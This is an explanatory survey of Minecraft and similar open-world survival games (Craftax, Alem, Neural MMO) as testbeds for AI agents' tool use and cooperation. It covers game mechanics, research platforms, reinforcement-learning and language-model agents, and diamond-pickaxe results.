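# Minecraft and other open-world survival games as tests of AI cooperation, tool use and safety

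## What is an open-world survival game, and why test AI agents in one?

An open-world survival game is a video game with a large world that players can explore freely. They must find food, avoid dangers and craft what they need, in whatever order they choose. The best-known example, Minecraft, has sold more than 425 million copies since the Swedish company Mojang released it in 2011. For about ten years, AI researchers have placed agents (AI systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose actions) in Minecraft and in smaller games that imitate it. They study how the agents make tools and work together and, more recently, whether they do so safely.

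### The rules of Minecraft

Minecraft's landscape is made of one-metre blocks of dirt, stone, wood, sand, ore, water and lava. The player sees through the eyes of a character who can walk, swim, break blocks and place them elsewhere. Items the character picks up go into an inventory with limited room, and the player crafts new items by combining existing ones according to fixed recipes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) count more than 350 recipes and about 30 kinds of creature to meet or fight in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*.

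In survival mode, the standard way of playing, the character starts with nothing. Two bars track health and hunger, and eating refills the hunger bar. Monsters appear at night (a full day and night lasts 20 minutes) and in dark places such as caves, so players build shelters and set out torches. A character who dies drops everything it was carrying and reappears at its bed, or at its original starting point if it has never slept in one. The dropped items vanish after five minutes, so a player can lose a good pickaxe as well as time. The danger depends on the difficulty setting. On Easy, monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill, while on Peaceful nobody needs to eat. Experiments use different settings, so an agent that "survived in Minecraft" may have faced much more danger in one experiment than in another.

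Many players can share one world, where they type messages in a text chat, give each other items and build together. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) write in *MineRL* that all the players exist in and affect the same world, so a tree that one player cuts down is gone for everyone.

Minecraft doesn't require players to pursue any particular goal, but it has something like an ending. Players say they have beaten the game when they have killed the Ender Dragon. To reach it, they travel through three separate regions, called dimensions. They start in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and caves. A portal made of obsidian, a hard black rock, takes them to the Nether, an underworld full of lava. There they hunt fiery creatures called blazes for their rods, which they grind into powder. They combine the powder with pearls from Endermen, tall monsters that teleport, to make Eyes of Ender.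 A thrown Eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground ruin with a portal that opens once all twelve of its frames hold an Eye. This portal leads to the End, where the dragon lives and regains health from crystals on top of tall pillars.

### From bare hands to a diamond pickaxe

Most research has dealt with a much earlier part of the game, the technology tree, a chain of items in which each tool is needed to get the materials for the next. The player first hits a tree with bare hands until a log comes loose. Logs become planks, and planks become sticks and a crafting table, a block that allows larger recipes. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks, then uses it to collect stone. Eleven pieces of stone are enough for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and the furnace, fueled by wood or coal, smelts three pieces of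 ore into three iron ingots. The ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe, which the player needs to mine diamonds. Diamonds lie deep underground, among lava and monsters, and three of them plus two sticks make a diamond pickaxe.

There are few ways around this order. *OmniJARVIS* (2024), a paper about an instruction-following Minecraft agent, includes a set of questions and answers explaining that neither a stone pickaxe nor a golden one will yield diamonds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed experienced human players along the route. The median player had a crafting table after about 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. There is no median for the diamond pickaxe because fewer than half the players made one within 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at the game's rate of 20 per second. Players can also lose progress.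 For example, a player who falls into lava with their only iron pickaxe has to make another.

The whole tree is far bigger than this branch. Guss and colleagues reported 371 distinct items and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to obtain them all.

### Two meanings of "tool use"

Research on these games often uses the word "tool" for two different things. An in-game tool is an object, such as a pickaxe or crafting table, that lets a player do something new. A software tool is a program, function or interface that an agent calls or writes to act. A common one is Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program control a Minecraft player and read its surroundings. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes agents that used Mineflayer, wrote their own helper functions, and also had a command line, file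 editing and web search.

Skill with in-game tools is poor evidence of skill with software tools, and vice versa. One agent can craft every type of pickaxe without using a software tool, while another can write tidy code that sends its character to mine iron with a wooden pickaxe, which cannot harvest it. A pickaxe can damage only the game world, but a command line can affect the computer on which the agent runs. Faldor and colleagues therefore prevented the programs that ran inside the game from starting processes or writing files.

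### Two kinds of agent

All the agents in this field repeatedly observe, decide and act. They differ in what each step involves and how quickly they repeat the cycle.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. It trains a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. At each step, the agent that Hafner and colleagues trained receives a 64-by-64-pixel image from the character's point of view, a count of every item in its inventory, the item in its hand, and its levels of health, hunger and breath. It then picks one action, and the game advances by a twentieth of a second. The agent earns one point the first time in each game that it obtains each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond, and loses a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it loses. A game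 ends when the character dies or after 30 minutes.

Training pushes the policy toward actions with a high expected return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

Here $r_{t+\tau}$ is the reward that arrives $\tau$ steps after the current step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which Hafner and colleagues set at 0.997. At 20 steps per second, a reward 17 seconds away keeps about 37% of its value. A diamond 20 minutes away keeps practically none, since $0.997^{24000}$ is smaller than $10^{-31}$. The points for logs, planks and furnaces matter so much because a reward for the diamond alone would give an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from.

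An agent may fail to earn even the first point. Baker and colleagues note that a player using an ordinary keyboard and mouse must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. A policy that pressed the button at random half the time would succeed with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, about one in a billion billion. Researchers address this by simplifying the controls or, as Baker and colleagues did, by training the policy to copy human play before reinforcement learning.

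A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions, usually through text or code. It may need no training in the game because the model was already trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft. Software called a scaffold gives the model memory, prompts and ways to act. In the set-up of Faldor and colleagues, the agent acts by writing short programs instead of pressing keys, and it receives text instead of images. One program might walk to a given spot and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent then receives the character's position, health and inventory, what the program found, or the error that stopped it, and uses this to write the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, long enough for the agent of Hafner and colleagues to make 670 decisions. The library handles the individual steps, so the language model mostly decides what to do next.

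Both kinds of agent usually work under partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the world. In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020), for example, an agent in a Minecraft maze has to find the one end that holds a reward, and it receives only a 32-by-32-pixel view from where it stands. When there are several agents, one may know where the iron is while another holds the pickaxe. Mineflayer makes considerably more of the world observable by giving agents data on nearby blocks, even those behind solid rock, but agents far apart still have to tell each other what they have found.

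### Why researchers use these games

The technology tree is one reason to test agents in these games. Many of its steps depend on earlier ones, so an agent has to follow a plan over thousands of actions and revise it after a loss. Baker and colleagues also argued that such an open-ended game resembles ordinary computer use, which is similarly varied, more closely than a narrow task does.

Procedural generation, in which an algorithm creates a new world for each game, also prevents agents from relying on a memorised map. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes the result as a virtually infinite number of levels. Hafner made the same point in Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* in 2025: "you can't just memorize a specific strategy". Memorisation helps much more with the rules. Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe in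 every world, and players have written down nearly everything there is to know about Minecraft. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, gathered more than 730,000 videos, 6,000 wiki pages and 340,000 forum posts about it. A language model trained on such material has learned the rules before it enters a new world. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their run could not show whether the model can play a game it has never seen.

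The shared world and the chat matter most for research on cooperation. Microsoft, which owns Minecraft, opened its research platform to the public in 2016. Its *Project Malmo, which lets researchers use Minecraft for AI research* advertised agents that could learn to talk to each other and to people. It also promised a common testing ground, so that researchers who had each been building their own test could compare results.

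A game also leaves a complete record. Faldor and colleagues kept every program, chat message and death, and they recommend studying teams of agents "in a setting where every step is visible" before trusting them with real tasks. Such a record shows what an agent did, but it is harder to work out why, and a game log helps with that no more than any other computer log.

Finally, failures in the game do little harm. Hafner contrasted Minecraft with robotics, where trial and error is far more expensive. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019) notes that experiments on commercial digital assistants can harm users and brands, while Minecraft players tolerate a mistake if it is amusing enough. Safety researchers can therefore test agents without anyone getting hurt, but the low stakes also make reckless behaviour harder to interpret. When dying sets a player back only a few minutes, recklessness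 can be a sensible way to play, so an agent that throws its character off a cliff has not shown that it would be careless with anything that matters.

For years, AI researchers tested agents in chess and StarCraft, a strategy game of rival armies, where the rules determine who wins and therefore which agent is better. Minecraft, as Fan and colleagues point out, has no specific reward to maximise and no fixed storyline to follow. Someone has to choose a goal, such as obtaining a diamond, surviving for ten days or killing the dragon, and that choice determines what the test measures. A team could strip a village bare on its way to kill the dragon, and the game would count the same victory. In a one-on-one match of chess or StarCraft, the other player is always an opponent, but agents in Minecraft can choose to help, ignore or rob one another unless the researcher's task or reward settles the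 matter.

### A short chronology

*The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) introduced Project Malmo, the first widely used link between Minecraft and AI programs. In 2017 Microsoft used it to hold a contest for cooperating agents, the Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge, which *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) counts among the early work on teams in the game. MineRL, a collection of recorded human play, followed in 2019, and competitions to obtain a diamond ran from that year to 2021. MineDojo, a large suite of tasks, and Video PreTraining came out in 2022. Agents driven by language models, such as Voyager and DEPS, arrived in 2023. In September 2026 a hobby project recorded a single language-model agent killing the dragon, and in October Faldor and colleagues reported that a team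 of four had finished the game.

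## Which game environments do researchers use, and how do they differ?

Researchers run these experiments on four kinds of platform: Minecraft itself, open-source engines for similar block-building games, fast two-dimensional games that keep Minecraft's technology tree, and Neural MMO, a game built for large numbers of agents. The platform determines how much of the world an agent sees, how it acts, how many other agents it meets and how much practice it can get, so two agents with the same score on different platforms may have solved different problems.

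### Minecraft itself

Minecraft's code is closed, so researchers use other software to connect AI agents to the game. Malmo connects them to a modified copy of Minecraft. A researcher writes a mission file that sets the starting world, the agent's equipment and the rewards, and several agents can join the same mission. MineRL runs on top of Malmo and stays closer to ordinary play, with one agent that receives an image, presses keys and moves a mouse. MineDojo builds on MineRL and adds a large suite of tasks, along with data on the agent's inventory and surroundings. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2025) point out in *Craftium* that MineDojo lets researchers adjust only preset options and doesn't support multiple agents.

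Minecraft is slow. Malagón and colleagues measured 72 steps per second, which they attributed partly to Java, Minecraft's programming language, and partly to features that experiments don't need but researchers can't remove. Minecraft also requires a monitor, so MineDojo has to imitate one in software.

Mineflayer joins a Minecraft server by exchanging the same messages as a human player's copy of the game, so ten agents connect as ten players. The agent uses a program to call functions for finding blocks, walking, digging, crafting, fighting and chatting, and it normally gets no picture of the game. The game runs at its usual 20 steps per second, and researchers can change the rules through server commands, settings and add-ons.

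### Open-source engines

Luanti, known as Minetest until 2024, is a free engine for block-building games. Malagón and colleagues built the Craftium platform on it. Craftium gives each agent an image from its character's point of view, and the agent can press any combination of 21 keys while moving the mouse. The keys alone allow $2^{21}$ combinations, about two million, so researchers usually limit the agent to the few that a task needs.

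Researchers write the rules for Craftium environments as short scripts in Lua, a simple programming language. In one example, about ten lines of code give the agent a point whenever it digs part of a tree and end the game when its character dies. Craftium ran at 2,747 steps per second, compared with 72 for MineDojo on the same machine, and at more than 12,000 with 16 copies running in parallel. It can hold only as many agents as the computer has processor cores.

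This much freedom also lets a researcher leave out something important. In Malagón and colleagues' sample survival world, an agent that collects two blocks of wood receives a wooden pickaxe and sword. It never has to craft either, so a high score is evidence that the agent can use tools but not that it can make them.

EleutherAI, a research group that wanted to study AI alignment outside language models, had earlier connected agents to the same engine with a program called Minetester. The group objected that adding a feature to MineRL meant reverse-engineering old code, and that the original Malmo had not been updated in five years. Minetester agents receive images of the game and act through key presses, and researchers can script their rewards, but EleutherAI described multi-agent support only as a plan.

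### Two-dimensional relatives of Minecraft

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified Minecraft seen from above. The world is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees an area of nine by seven at a time. The player collects wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds, fights zombies and skeletons, and has to keep up its levels of food, water and rest. It has only 17 actions, including a separate one for making each tool, so making a stone pickaxe takes a single action beside a table. In each game, the player earns a point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements.

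Crafter was still too slow for the billions of steps that reinforcement learning can use. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote it to run on a graphics processor and then made a much bigger game, also called Craftax. The bigger game has nine floors of caves and dungeons, 65 achievements, 19 kinds of creature (Crafter has three), and potions whose effects change from game to game. One of its designers, who knew the rules well and could pause before every move, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in one game.

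Other groups then added more players, in games with similar names. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) presented two games. Craftax-MA puts any number of agents into the full nine-floor world, with either individual rewards or a shared reward, where every agent receives whatever any of them earns. Craftax-Coop gives three agents different jobs and makes them trade.

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) introduces a separate game called Multi-Agent Craftax, or MAC. It uses Crafter's single-floor world and records which agent placed each crafting table, so researchers can count how often agents use one another's tables. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) extends Craftax-Coop into Alem, which adds a text interface for language models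 and tasks that need joint action.

### Neural MMO

Neural MMO imitates massively multiplayer online games. Agents forage for food and water, fight, and trade on a market open to everyone on the map. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard game with 128 agents, eight professions and 16 types of item, each with ten quality levels. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) reports that the environment can support more than 1,000 agents, although that contest used 128, in 16 teams.

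Neural MMO 2.0 lets researchers define goals and rewards for each agent or team. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the next contest, in which each agent received its own task at the start, such as reaching a place, acquiring an item or defeating other agents. A contestant's score was the number of tasks completed, so the contest did not necessarily test teamwork, even with a large population of agents. Suárez and colleagues had planned team tasks but postponed them because the learning software couldn't yet handle them well.

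### The platforms side by side

The speeds below come from different machines and tests, so only large differences are meaningful. Matthews and colleagues timed Crafter and Craftax while agents were learning. They couldn't get learning to work in MineRL, so they timed it with random actions, which makes it look faster by comparison. Malagón and colleagues also used random actions for MineDojo and Craftium. The Neural MMO figure counts each agent's step separately, so 3,000 agent steps per second advance a population of 128 agents by about 23 steps per second.

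| Platform | What an agent sees | Actions | Agents | Steps per second | Changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmo | Images, data on nearby blocks, or both | Movement and tool commands | Several | About 20 by default | Mission files |
| MineRL | Image | Keys and mouse | One | 133 | Very little |
| MineDojo | Image, inventory and nearby blocks | Movement, camera and ready-made crafting | One | 72 | Preset options |
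| Mineflayer | Data on blocks, creatures and items around the character | Function calls in a program | As many as the server holds | About 20 | Server commands, settings and add-ons |
| Craftium | Image | 21 keys and mouse | Up to the number of processor cores | 2,747 (over 12,000 in parallel) | Lua scripts |
| Minetester | Image | Keys and mouse | One | – | Lua scripts |
| Crafter | Image of 9 × 7 squares | 17 | One | 1,580 | Editing the code |
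| Craftax | Symbols or image, 11 × 9 squares | 43 | One | 266,961 | Editing the code |
| MAC | Symbols or image, 9 × 7 squares | 17 | Four in the experiments | Over 27,000 | Choice of rewards |
| Craftax-MA | As Craftax, plus teammates | 53 | Any number; up to four in the experiments | About 73,000 with four agents | Choice of rewards |
| Craftax-Coop | As Craftax-MA, plus teammates' health, roles and requests | 53, plus requests and gifts | Three | About 80,000 | Fixed roles |
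| Alem | Symbols, image or text | 60 | Three in the main tests | Over 5,700 | One difficulty setting |
| Neural MMO 2.0 | Structured data | Moving, fighting, using items, trading | 128 as standard | 3,000 agent steps per processor core | Custom tasks and rewards |

Matthews and colleagues count 43 actions in Craftax, but Al Omari and colleagues write that their games keep all 53 of its actions.

### How the interface changes the difficulty

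To mine iron, an agent that works from pixels with a keyboard and mouse has to recognise the ore in an image, turn until the ore is in the middle of the view, and hold down a button until the block breaks. EleutherAI found that a standard learning algorithm couldn't even learn to break wood this way until the group held the digging key down permanently, removed most other actions, and added rewards for jumping and for having a tree in view. The agent then learned the task, but these changes had made it much easier.

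Symbolic input spares an agent from having to recognize objects in images. Craftax can give an agent a list of 8,268 numbers that encode the block, item and creature on each visible square, along with the character's inventory and health. The agent still can't see past the edge of its view or into the dark. Matthews and colleagues defend this format by arguing that exploration and memory, which they want to test, don't depend on pixels. The symbolic version also runs about ten times faster than the version with images.

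Mineflayer lets a program search all the data that a Minecraft server sends to a player, which covers the surrounding land from top to bottom, including every block inside the rock. An ordinary copy of the game receives the same data but draws only the surfaces that the player could see. With Mineflayer, an agent can get the coordinates of the nearest diamond ore through any thickness of stone. Players call this "X-ray" when somebody does it with a modified game, and many servers ban it as cheating. The data cover only the area that the server has loaded for that player, so an agent still has to travel to find distant things.

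A route-planning add-on can then take the character to those coordinates. It plots a path around drops and lava and, if the researcher permits, digs through walls or builds bridges. A human player does all of this by eye, and also has to search for ore that a program using Mineflayer can look up. The add-on complicates safety research because it may be what caused a character's death on the way to the ore. A log of deaths alone wouldn't show whether the language model's instructions had been careless.

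The environments also differ in whether the game waits for the agent. A Minecraft server keeps running while a language model writes its next program, and a zombie may kill the character in the meantime. Malagón and colleagues changed Luanti so that the game can wait for a slow agent, and the Craftax games advance only when the agents have chosen their actions. A careful but slow model is therefore at a disadvantage in Minecraft that it wouldn't have in Alem.

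### Why a graphics processor helps

In most reinforcement learning, the game runs on a computer's main processor and the neural network runs on a graphics processor, a chip that does thousands of similar calculations at once. The two processors have to exchange data at every step. Craftax avoids this exchange because it is written in JAX, a programming library that lets the whole game run on the graphics processor with the network. Matthews and colleagues ran up to 4,096 copies of the game at the same time.

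Al Omari and colleagues trained four agents in Craftax-MA for 250 million steps, which took 57 minutes on a single L40S graphics processor. At MineDojo's 72 steps per second, the same number of steps would take 40 days, not counting time for learning. An agent also needs about 60 steps to get one log from a tree in Minecraft, compared with one in Craftax. Craftax's speed lets researchers repeat a training run several times, which they need to do because runs that differ only in their random starting point can end with different scores.

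The method limits what the rules can contain. JAX requires the size of every list to be set in advance, so the single-floor version of Craftax allows at most three zombies, three cows and two skeletons at once. The copies also can't take different branches of the program. The simplest way to give a copy a new world when it needs one is to have every copy generate nine new floors at every step and discard nearly all of them. Matthews and colleagues instead generate one new world for every 16 copies and hand these out as needed, which roughly doubles the speed.

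Games can run fast without a graphics processor. Puffer AI's *PufferLib 3.0* reports training speeds of 500,000 to a million steps per second for Neural MMO, and the company's own games exceed a million on one core of an ordinary processor because they are written in C, a fast low-level language. Game speed hardly matters for language-model agents. Tessera and colleagues needed 10 to 30 hours on three large graphics processors to run one model through 20 games of Alem at one difficulty level, and nearly all of that time would have gone to the model's own calculations.

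### The rules of Craftax-Coop

A single skilled player can finish Craftax alone, so adding players doesn't by itself create a need for cooperation. Al Omari and colleagues designed Craftax-Coop to create one. It has three agents, each with a fixed role:

- **The Miner** gathers stone and ores. Only the Miner can make pickaxes, make and place torches, or place the stone blocks that shelter sleeping agents.
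- **The Forager** supplies food and water. Only the Forager can hunt animals, draw water from lakes and fountains, or plant and harvest crops. It can carry more food and water than the others.
- **The Warrior** fights. It does twice the basic damage of the others, and only the Warrior can make swords of stone or better. It can also collect bows and make arrows.

All three can move, sleep, enchant equipment and improve their strength, dexterity and intelligence.

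Agents trade by broadcasting a request for a particular resource. The request stays open for 10 steps, during which a teammate who has the resource can give it from any distance. Agents can give wood, stone, ores, food and water, but not finished tools. A Warrior who wants a diamond sword therefore asks for diamond, waits for the Miner to find and send some, and makes the sword itself. Requests are the only messages in the game. Each agent sees its own surroundings and inventory, its teammates' health, roles and open requests, and the direction of any teammate outside its view.

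Hunger, thirst, exhaustion, enemies and hits from teammates all reduce health. An agent whose health reaches zero can do nothing until a teammate comes to it and uses the general interaction command. It then revives with its inventory intact and one point of health. The game ends only when all three agents are dead at the same time. If the Forager dies and nobody revives it, the other two cannot get more food or water and will eventually die too.

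In Craftax-Coop, each agent can earn a reward for each achievement once per game, and all three agents receive every reward. Some achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, are open to only one role. The team can earn at most 581 points, and researchers often report normalised return, the percentage of that maximum the agents obtained. An agent that gives its water to a teammate shares any reward the teammate then earns. Craftax-Coop can therefore test whether agents learn to help when helping increases their own reward, but not whether they would help when it reduces that reward.

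### What Alem changes

Alem keeps the three roles but lets any agent try any job. Specialists always succeed, while others succeed with probability $1-\alpha$, which is 70%, 40% and 10% at the Easy, Medium and Hard difficulty settings ($\alpha$ = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9).

The game also marks some blocks, creatures and building sites as joint tasks, and the selection changes with every game. In a synchronous task, two or more agents must act on the same target in the same step. Some of these tasks give nothing to an agent that tries alone, while others give less for solo work and a bonus for joint work. In a handover, one agent starts the job and another must finish it before time runs out. The time limit is 9 to 17 steps on Easy and 3 to 6 on Hard. Making diamond equipment always takes two agents at the same forge in the same step.

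Raising $\alpha$ makes joint tasks harder to carry out but doesn't change their number or the map. Tessera and colleagues can therefore attribute a drop in score to the difficulty of coordinating, since it is unlikely to come from a world with fewer chances to score. Rewards are individual by default, and only agents that took part in a joint task receive its bonus.

A language model playing Alem reads a description of its surroundings, its available actions and the number of agents needed for each visible joint task. It can send messages to its teammates and keep private notes. A reinforcement-learning agent has to discover that a boulder takes two players. The language model is told this, but it still has to get both players there at the right moment.

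### Choosing a platform

None of these platforms combines Minecraft's richness, Craftax's speed and Alem's ease of control. Craftium comes closest, but even with 16 copies running in parallel it reaches only about a twentieth of Craftax's speed.

Speed matters most when studying what agents learn by trial and error. Testing whether a shared reward helps or hurts a team requires training many teams from scratch with and without it, and Craftax-MA runs fast enough to make this practical. MAC suits the narrower question of whether agents use each other's tools. Neural MMO is best suited to studying markets and competition among many agents. Al Omari and colleagues observe that most of its complexity comes from the other agents, whereas the challenge in Craftax comes from the world itself.

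Alem is better for comparing how well language models coordinate, because one setting changes the difficulty of coordination and little else. Minecraft with Mineflayer offers far less control, but it allows projects that last for hours and can include human players, which makes it more useful for finding behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Craftium is more practical for testing a particular behaviour, such as whether agents will break into a house to get the wood they need. A few lines of Lua can record every block an agent breaks, and the researcher can run the same scene with the house, without it, and with a forest nearby.

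## How do agents learn to make and use tools?

Trial and error copes badly with a technology tree because each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose that making a diamond pickaxe took ten steps, and that an untrained agent had a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. Its chance of getting through the whole chain in one game would be

$$P = p^n = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

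or one in ten billion. With ten-minute games, the agent could expect to play for about 190,000 years before it made a pickaxe.

Rewards for the intermediate items shorten this enormously. The agent needs about ten games to complete the first step by chance. If it then repeats that step in every game, it needs about ten more games to complete the second, and so on, for a total of about $n/p = 100$ games. But this assumes that the agent never forgets a step and that it can reach each new one by chance. In Minecraft with an ordinary keyboard and mouse, an agent acting at random doesn't complete even the first step. Baker and colleagues rewarded an untrained policy for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and it still earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably.

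Researchers have found four main ways around the problem. An agent can copy people, practise in a simulation, write programs, or follow a plan from a language model.

### Copying human players

Online videos contain a huge amount of Minecraft play, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues' method, Video PreTraining, fills in the missing key presses. The team paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They then trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer from video what the player was pressing at each moment. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can also use the frames that come afterwards. If a block of a tree disappears, the player was probably holding down the attack button. The network correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it hadn't trained on.

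The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, threw out everything with overlays or from the wrong game mode, and used the network to label the remaining 70,000 hours. A second network learned to imitate the labelled play. It played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with the paid players' 5.44, but it did chop down trees, and further training could build on that.

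In the first stage of that training, the network imitated a smaller set of videos showing the opening minutes of new games. In the second, it played about 1.3 million ten-minute games with reinforcement learning, earning points for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with more points for later items. A penalty kept its behavior close to what it had learned by imitating people. Without the penalty, the agent never got past crafting tables, probably because it lost the skills for later steps before it had a chance to use them.

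The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of its games, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%, so they were nearly five times as likely to make the diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues called the agent human-level at mining diamonds. That is fair for ten-minute games, although the agent had trained on this exact task for the equivalent of more than 20 years.

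### Practising in a learned simulation

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action, so the agent can practise without playing the actual game. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), trains three networks together. The world model learns from the agent's stored games to predict the next moment, the reward and whether the game is over. It then starts from moments in those games and generates sequences of about 16 steps, less than a second of play. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after the sequence ends. The third, the actor, shifts toward actions that lead to higher estimates. The improved actor then plays the real game and collects new data for the world model.

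Hafner and colleagues describe the Minecraft experiment in a 2023 preprint. Each DreamerV3 agent played 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours, spread over 64 copies of the game. This took nine days on a single graphics processor. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, while none of the other algorithms tested found any. Yet by the end of training, DreamerV3 was still getting diamonds in only 0.4% of its games. Each agent could fail that often and still find a diamond because it played at least 2,700 games.

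DreamerV3 used no recordings of human play, but people had effectively written the technology tree into its twelve-item reward. Its controls were also easier than a human player's, because it could craft an item with a single command and didn't have to hold down a button to break a block.

Dreamer 4, described by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, never touches the real game during training. The researchers had robots in mind, since letting a half-trained robot learn by trial and error can be unsafe. Dreamer 4 learned entirely from 2,541 hours of the recorded play that the Video PreTraining team had paid for and released. Training had three phases:

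1. The world model learned to predict the next frames of video from the player's key presses and mouse movements.
2. The researchers added outputs that imitate the players and predict whether the agent has completed each of 20 tasks.
3. The policy practised inside the simulation, using the predicted successes as its reward. A penalty again kept it close to human play.

Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it got diamonds in seven games (0.7%). An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model with far more general training on images and text, learned only by imitating the players and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the simulation helped most with the hardest items.

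Dreamer 4's simulation was accurate enough for a human player to complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. However, it kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason, so it was poorly suited to practising longer tasks such as a 20-minute trip underground. During the test, the researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of tasks leading to diamonds, so it never had to work out that it needed iron first.

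Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap write that Dreamer 4 outperformed the imitation-only version of Video PreTraining with 100 times less data. They count all 270,000 hours of video that the earlier team collected. If they counted only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, the ratio would be about 28. The comparison also excludes the version of Video PreTraining trained with reinforcement learning, which got diamonds far more often but practised in the real game.

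### Writing programs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, trained no network at all. Their agent, Voyager, used GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest language model, to write JavaScript programs for Mineflayer. It worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 chose the next task. It received the character's inventory, health and surroundings, a list of past successes and failures, and the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.
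2. The scaffold searched a library of earlier programs for the five most relevant ones. GPT-4 then wrote a new program, which could call them.
3. The program ran in the game. GPT-4 received any error messages along with feedback, such as a note that the character needed two more planks, and rewrote the program.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the character had completed the task. If it had, the program went into the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

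Voyager built up software tools as it made in-game tools. The agents in the Gemini experiment by Faldor and colleagues also accumulated helper functions, 42 in all, although their scaffold had no ready-made skill library.

Voyager received no numerical reward. In three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting, it made iron tools every time and a diamond tool once. Without its skill library, it never made a diamond tool. Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a new world with its library and told it to make a diamond pickaxe. It succeeded in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three, after 36 rounds. GPT-4 could therefore often do the task without the library, which mainly saved time.

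The order of tasks mattered more. When tasks were chosen at random instead of by GPT-4, the agent discovered 93% fewer different items. This fits the calculation at the start of the section, since a task attempted too early will fail however well the agent writes code. Removing the check by the second GPT-4 cut discoveries by 73%.

The instance of GPT-4 that chose tasks proposed copper swords, which didn't exist in the game, and the one that wrote code tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The checker once failed to recognise a piece of string as evidence that the character had killed a spider. Passing a faulty program could do more damage than missing a success in this way, because the program would enter the library and later programs could build on it.

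### Planning with a memory

A language model can also break a goal into smaller ones, such as getting wood and then stone, and pass each to a separate policy that controls the character's movements, instead of writing the control code itself. Such a planner could supply the sequence of tasks that researchers had to write for Dreamer 4.

*JARVIS-1* (2023) combined planning with a memory, using a language model that takes images as well as text. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of Minecraft tasks for such models, reports that agents with this design can complete more than 200 tasks. That number shows the range of tasks they can do, but not how reliably they complete a long one, such as making a diamond pickaxe. Success rates are also hard to interpret because they depend on both the plan and the policy that carries it out. An agent that comes back without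 iron may have had a bad plan, or it may have walked into lava while following a good one. Wang and colleagues also object that planners which break goals down according to Minecraft's recipes have less freedom to explore.

Giving an agent more memory does not always improve its performance. Ju and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, different numbers of past images from the game. It completed 23% of tasks with one image, 41% with 10 or 20, and 38% with 50. The researchers suspect that old images interfere with current decisions. But the images came from the last part of a single game, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of remembering plans that worked in earlier games.

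### Comparing the diamond results

The table gives the main result for each system with a measured success rate at the diamond stage.

| System | Learned from | Reward | Sees and controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining (2022) | Recorded play, 70,000 hours of web video, then about 1.3 million practice games | Points for each item | Image; keyboard and mouse | Diamonds in almost 20% of 10-minute games |
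| DreamerV3 (2023) | 1,400 hours of its own play | One point for each of 12 items | Small image and inventory; simplified crafting and digging | Diamonds in 0.4% of games of up to 30 minutes |
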